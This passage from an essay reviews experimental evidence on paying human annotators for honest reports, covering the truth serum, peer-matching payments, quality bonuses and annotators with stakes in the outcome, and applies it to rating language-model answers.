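This is strong evidence that people can find an uninformative equilibrium, but the game made it unusually easy. The players interacted repeatedly, so each could learn what the others were doing. Annotators who work alone would find it harder to coordinate. Honesty also took no effort in the game, because players already knew what they were asked to report. Flat pay would probably do worse if players had to read two long answers before reporting.

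Prelec's truth serum, which pays more for an answer that is more common than people predicted, has done better. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, gave people lists of brand names, scientific terms and other items and asked which they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so the researchers could detect some false claims without knowing what each person really recognised.

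People whose pay depended on the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer invented items than people in the control groups. Participants who received the payments without an explanation made fewer false claims as the survey went on. The truth serum also worked better than asking people to swear to tell the truth.

In this task, the payment heavily penalises false claims because few people say they recognise an item that doesn't exist. A choice between two email replies doesn't offer the same contrast. An annotator who prefers the unpopular reply may be paid less if she hides her preference, but how much less depends on how well she and the other annotators predict other people's preferences. The experiment shows that the truth serum can discourage false claims of recognition, but it doesn't show how well the method would reveal an ordinary preference.

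In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen compared more than a dozen financial and social incentives among online workers who answered questions about a website's content. Workers were more accurate when they had financial incentives and were also told to think about how their peers would respond. Most of the other schemes had weak effects.

The successful schemes changed both what workers thought about and what they expected to earn, so either could have caused the improvement. Comparing so many schemes can also make one look effective by luck. If a dozen schemes all do nothing and a researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will seem to work is about 46%.

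The task also had better and worse answers, and thinking about peers can help people find the better ones because other people's views are evidence. On questions about taste, it may make answers worse. Charness and colleagues give the example of asking people how likely they think it is that God exists and paying them for matching the average reply. Atheists and devout believers would both have a reason to move their answers towards the middle. Payments for matching others are better suited to questions about social norms, where the developer wants to know what people think others believe.

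### Bonuses for good work

The evidence is more encouraging when a developer wants to prevent carelessness and can check the work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiments compared the results of workers who were offered a bonus for good work with those of workers who were not.

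Bonuses improved quality on some tasks, including proofreading, but not on others. The researchers suggest that bonuses help when trying harder can noticeably improve the work. A proofreader who looks longer at a page will find more spelling mistakes, but extra effort does little for a task that a worker either can or can't do.

The same probably applies to comparing answers from language models. A bonus should help when an annotator has to check a calculation or find an unsupported claim. It should do little when she has to say which of two greetings is friendlier, since she might spend longer on them and still give much the same answer.

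The bonus also had to be large enough for workers to notice. Once it was, the exact standard they had to reach made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier theory of gold questions, in which an annotator works out how many pairs she can skip and still pass. If workers had calculated this carefully, changing the standard should have changed their effort. They may have been unsure how the researchers would measure quality, or they may have tried to do well once they knew quality mattered.

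### Why the results differ

Complexity explains part of the difference between these studies, but the truth serum worked even when nobody had explained it to the participants. How much a false report changes the payment may matter more. In Weaver and Prelec's survey, false claims had a large effect on people's scores. In the Pittsburgh experiment, moving a report from 0.8 to 0.7 cost half a cent on average, and it raised the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the unlikely urn came up. Students could see that gain directly but had to calculate the loss.

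This could also explain why feedback helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. Feedback shows people what the payments most visibly reward. When lies cost little and sometimes earn a conspicuous benefit, more experience can make people less honest. A developer shouldn't assume that annotators will learn to be truthful with enough experience under a proper rule.

Raising the prize would increase the expected loss from each lie, but it wouldn't change which reports looked safe. Under the binarised rule, a given report has the same chance of winning a $16 prize as an $8 one. Someone who prefers balanced odds may keep choosing them, so larger payments may not fix the problem. Danz and colleagues didn't vary the size of the prize, which leaves this open.

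About half of the students who knew only that accuracy paid were truthful in every round, compared with 15% of those who saw the numbers. The first group had to trust the researchers, who offered to explain the payment rule at the end of the experiment if anybody asked. Only one of the 60 did.

This version of the experiment had no comparison group without any payment for accuracy, so it can't show that the hidden payment caused the honesty, or that developers should keep the formula secret. Students might have been honest without the payment, because they had no reason to prefer one urn to the other and repeating the number they had just seen was the easiest thing to do. Most players in Gao and colleagues' game were also honest without being paid for it.

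Annotators may trust a developer less than students trust a university laboratory, especially if they have had work rejected without explanation. If an annotator has a stake in the model that the developer hasn't deducted from her pay, the developer can promise only that honesty maximises her *payment*, not that it is her best choice.

### Participants with something else at stake

In most of these experiments, participants had no stake in their reports beyond the payment for them. Armantier and Treich (2013) are an exception. In *Eliciting beliefs*, they combined theory with an experiment on scoring rules to study people who had a financial stake in the event they were predicting, or could also bet on it, and found "complex distortions" in the reported beliefs. According to Charness and colleagues, the more people bet on an event, the more biased their reported probability of it was.

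A participant in this position can use her report as insurance. Suppose an annotator will receive $5 if the next user chooses the polite reply, and she thinks the chance of that is 50%. Under the $10 quadratic rule, if she reports honestly, she gets $12.50 in total if he chooses the polite reply and $7.50 if he doesn't. If she reports 40% instead, she gets $11.40 or $8.40. The lie costs her 10 cents on average and reduces the difference between the two outcomes from $5 to $3.

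Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 result by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can reveal a person's belief about an event she has a stake in unless the researcher fully knows her attitude to money. When the stake is a bet in the experiment, experimenters can reduce the problem by paying for either the bet or the report, chosen at random. A developer can't do this with an annotator who cares about the finished model, because the model will affect her whatever the developer pays her.

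A bet on an event also differs from a stake in a model. Someone who has bet on an event can't make it more likely by reporting a higher number, so she misreports only to reduce her risk. An annotator who wants a blunter chatbot lies to change what the developer trains, and would do so even if she didn't mind risk. Armantier and Treich's experiment shows that outside interests distort reports, but it doesn't measure how much people would misreport to influence a result.

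Weaver and Prelec gave some participants a competing incentive to exaggerate what they recognised, so a false report directly earned them something, as it would for an annotator with a stake. The truth serum still reduced false claims, and its payment for honesty was large enough to outweigh the competing incentive. But Weaver and Prelec had set that incentive themselves, whereas a developer rarely knows how large an annotator's stake is.

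None of the experiments discussed here gave people a stake in how a trained model would behave, and none used a scoring rule or peer payments to reward them for comparing language model answers. Neither the Prolific experiment on gold questions nor the sushi tests of peer payments compared people who were offered a payment for honesty with people who weren't, so they don't fill this gap.
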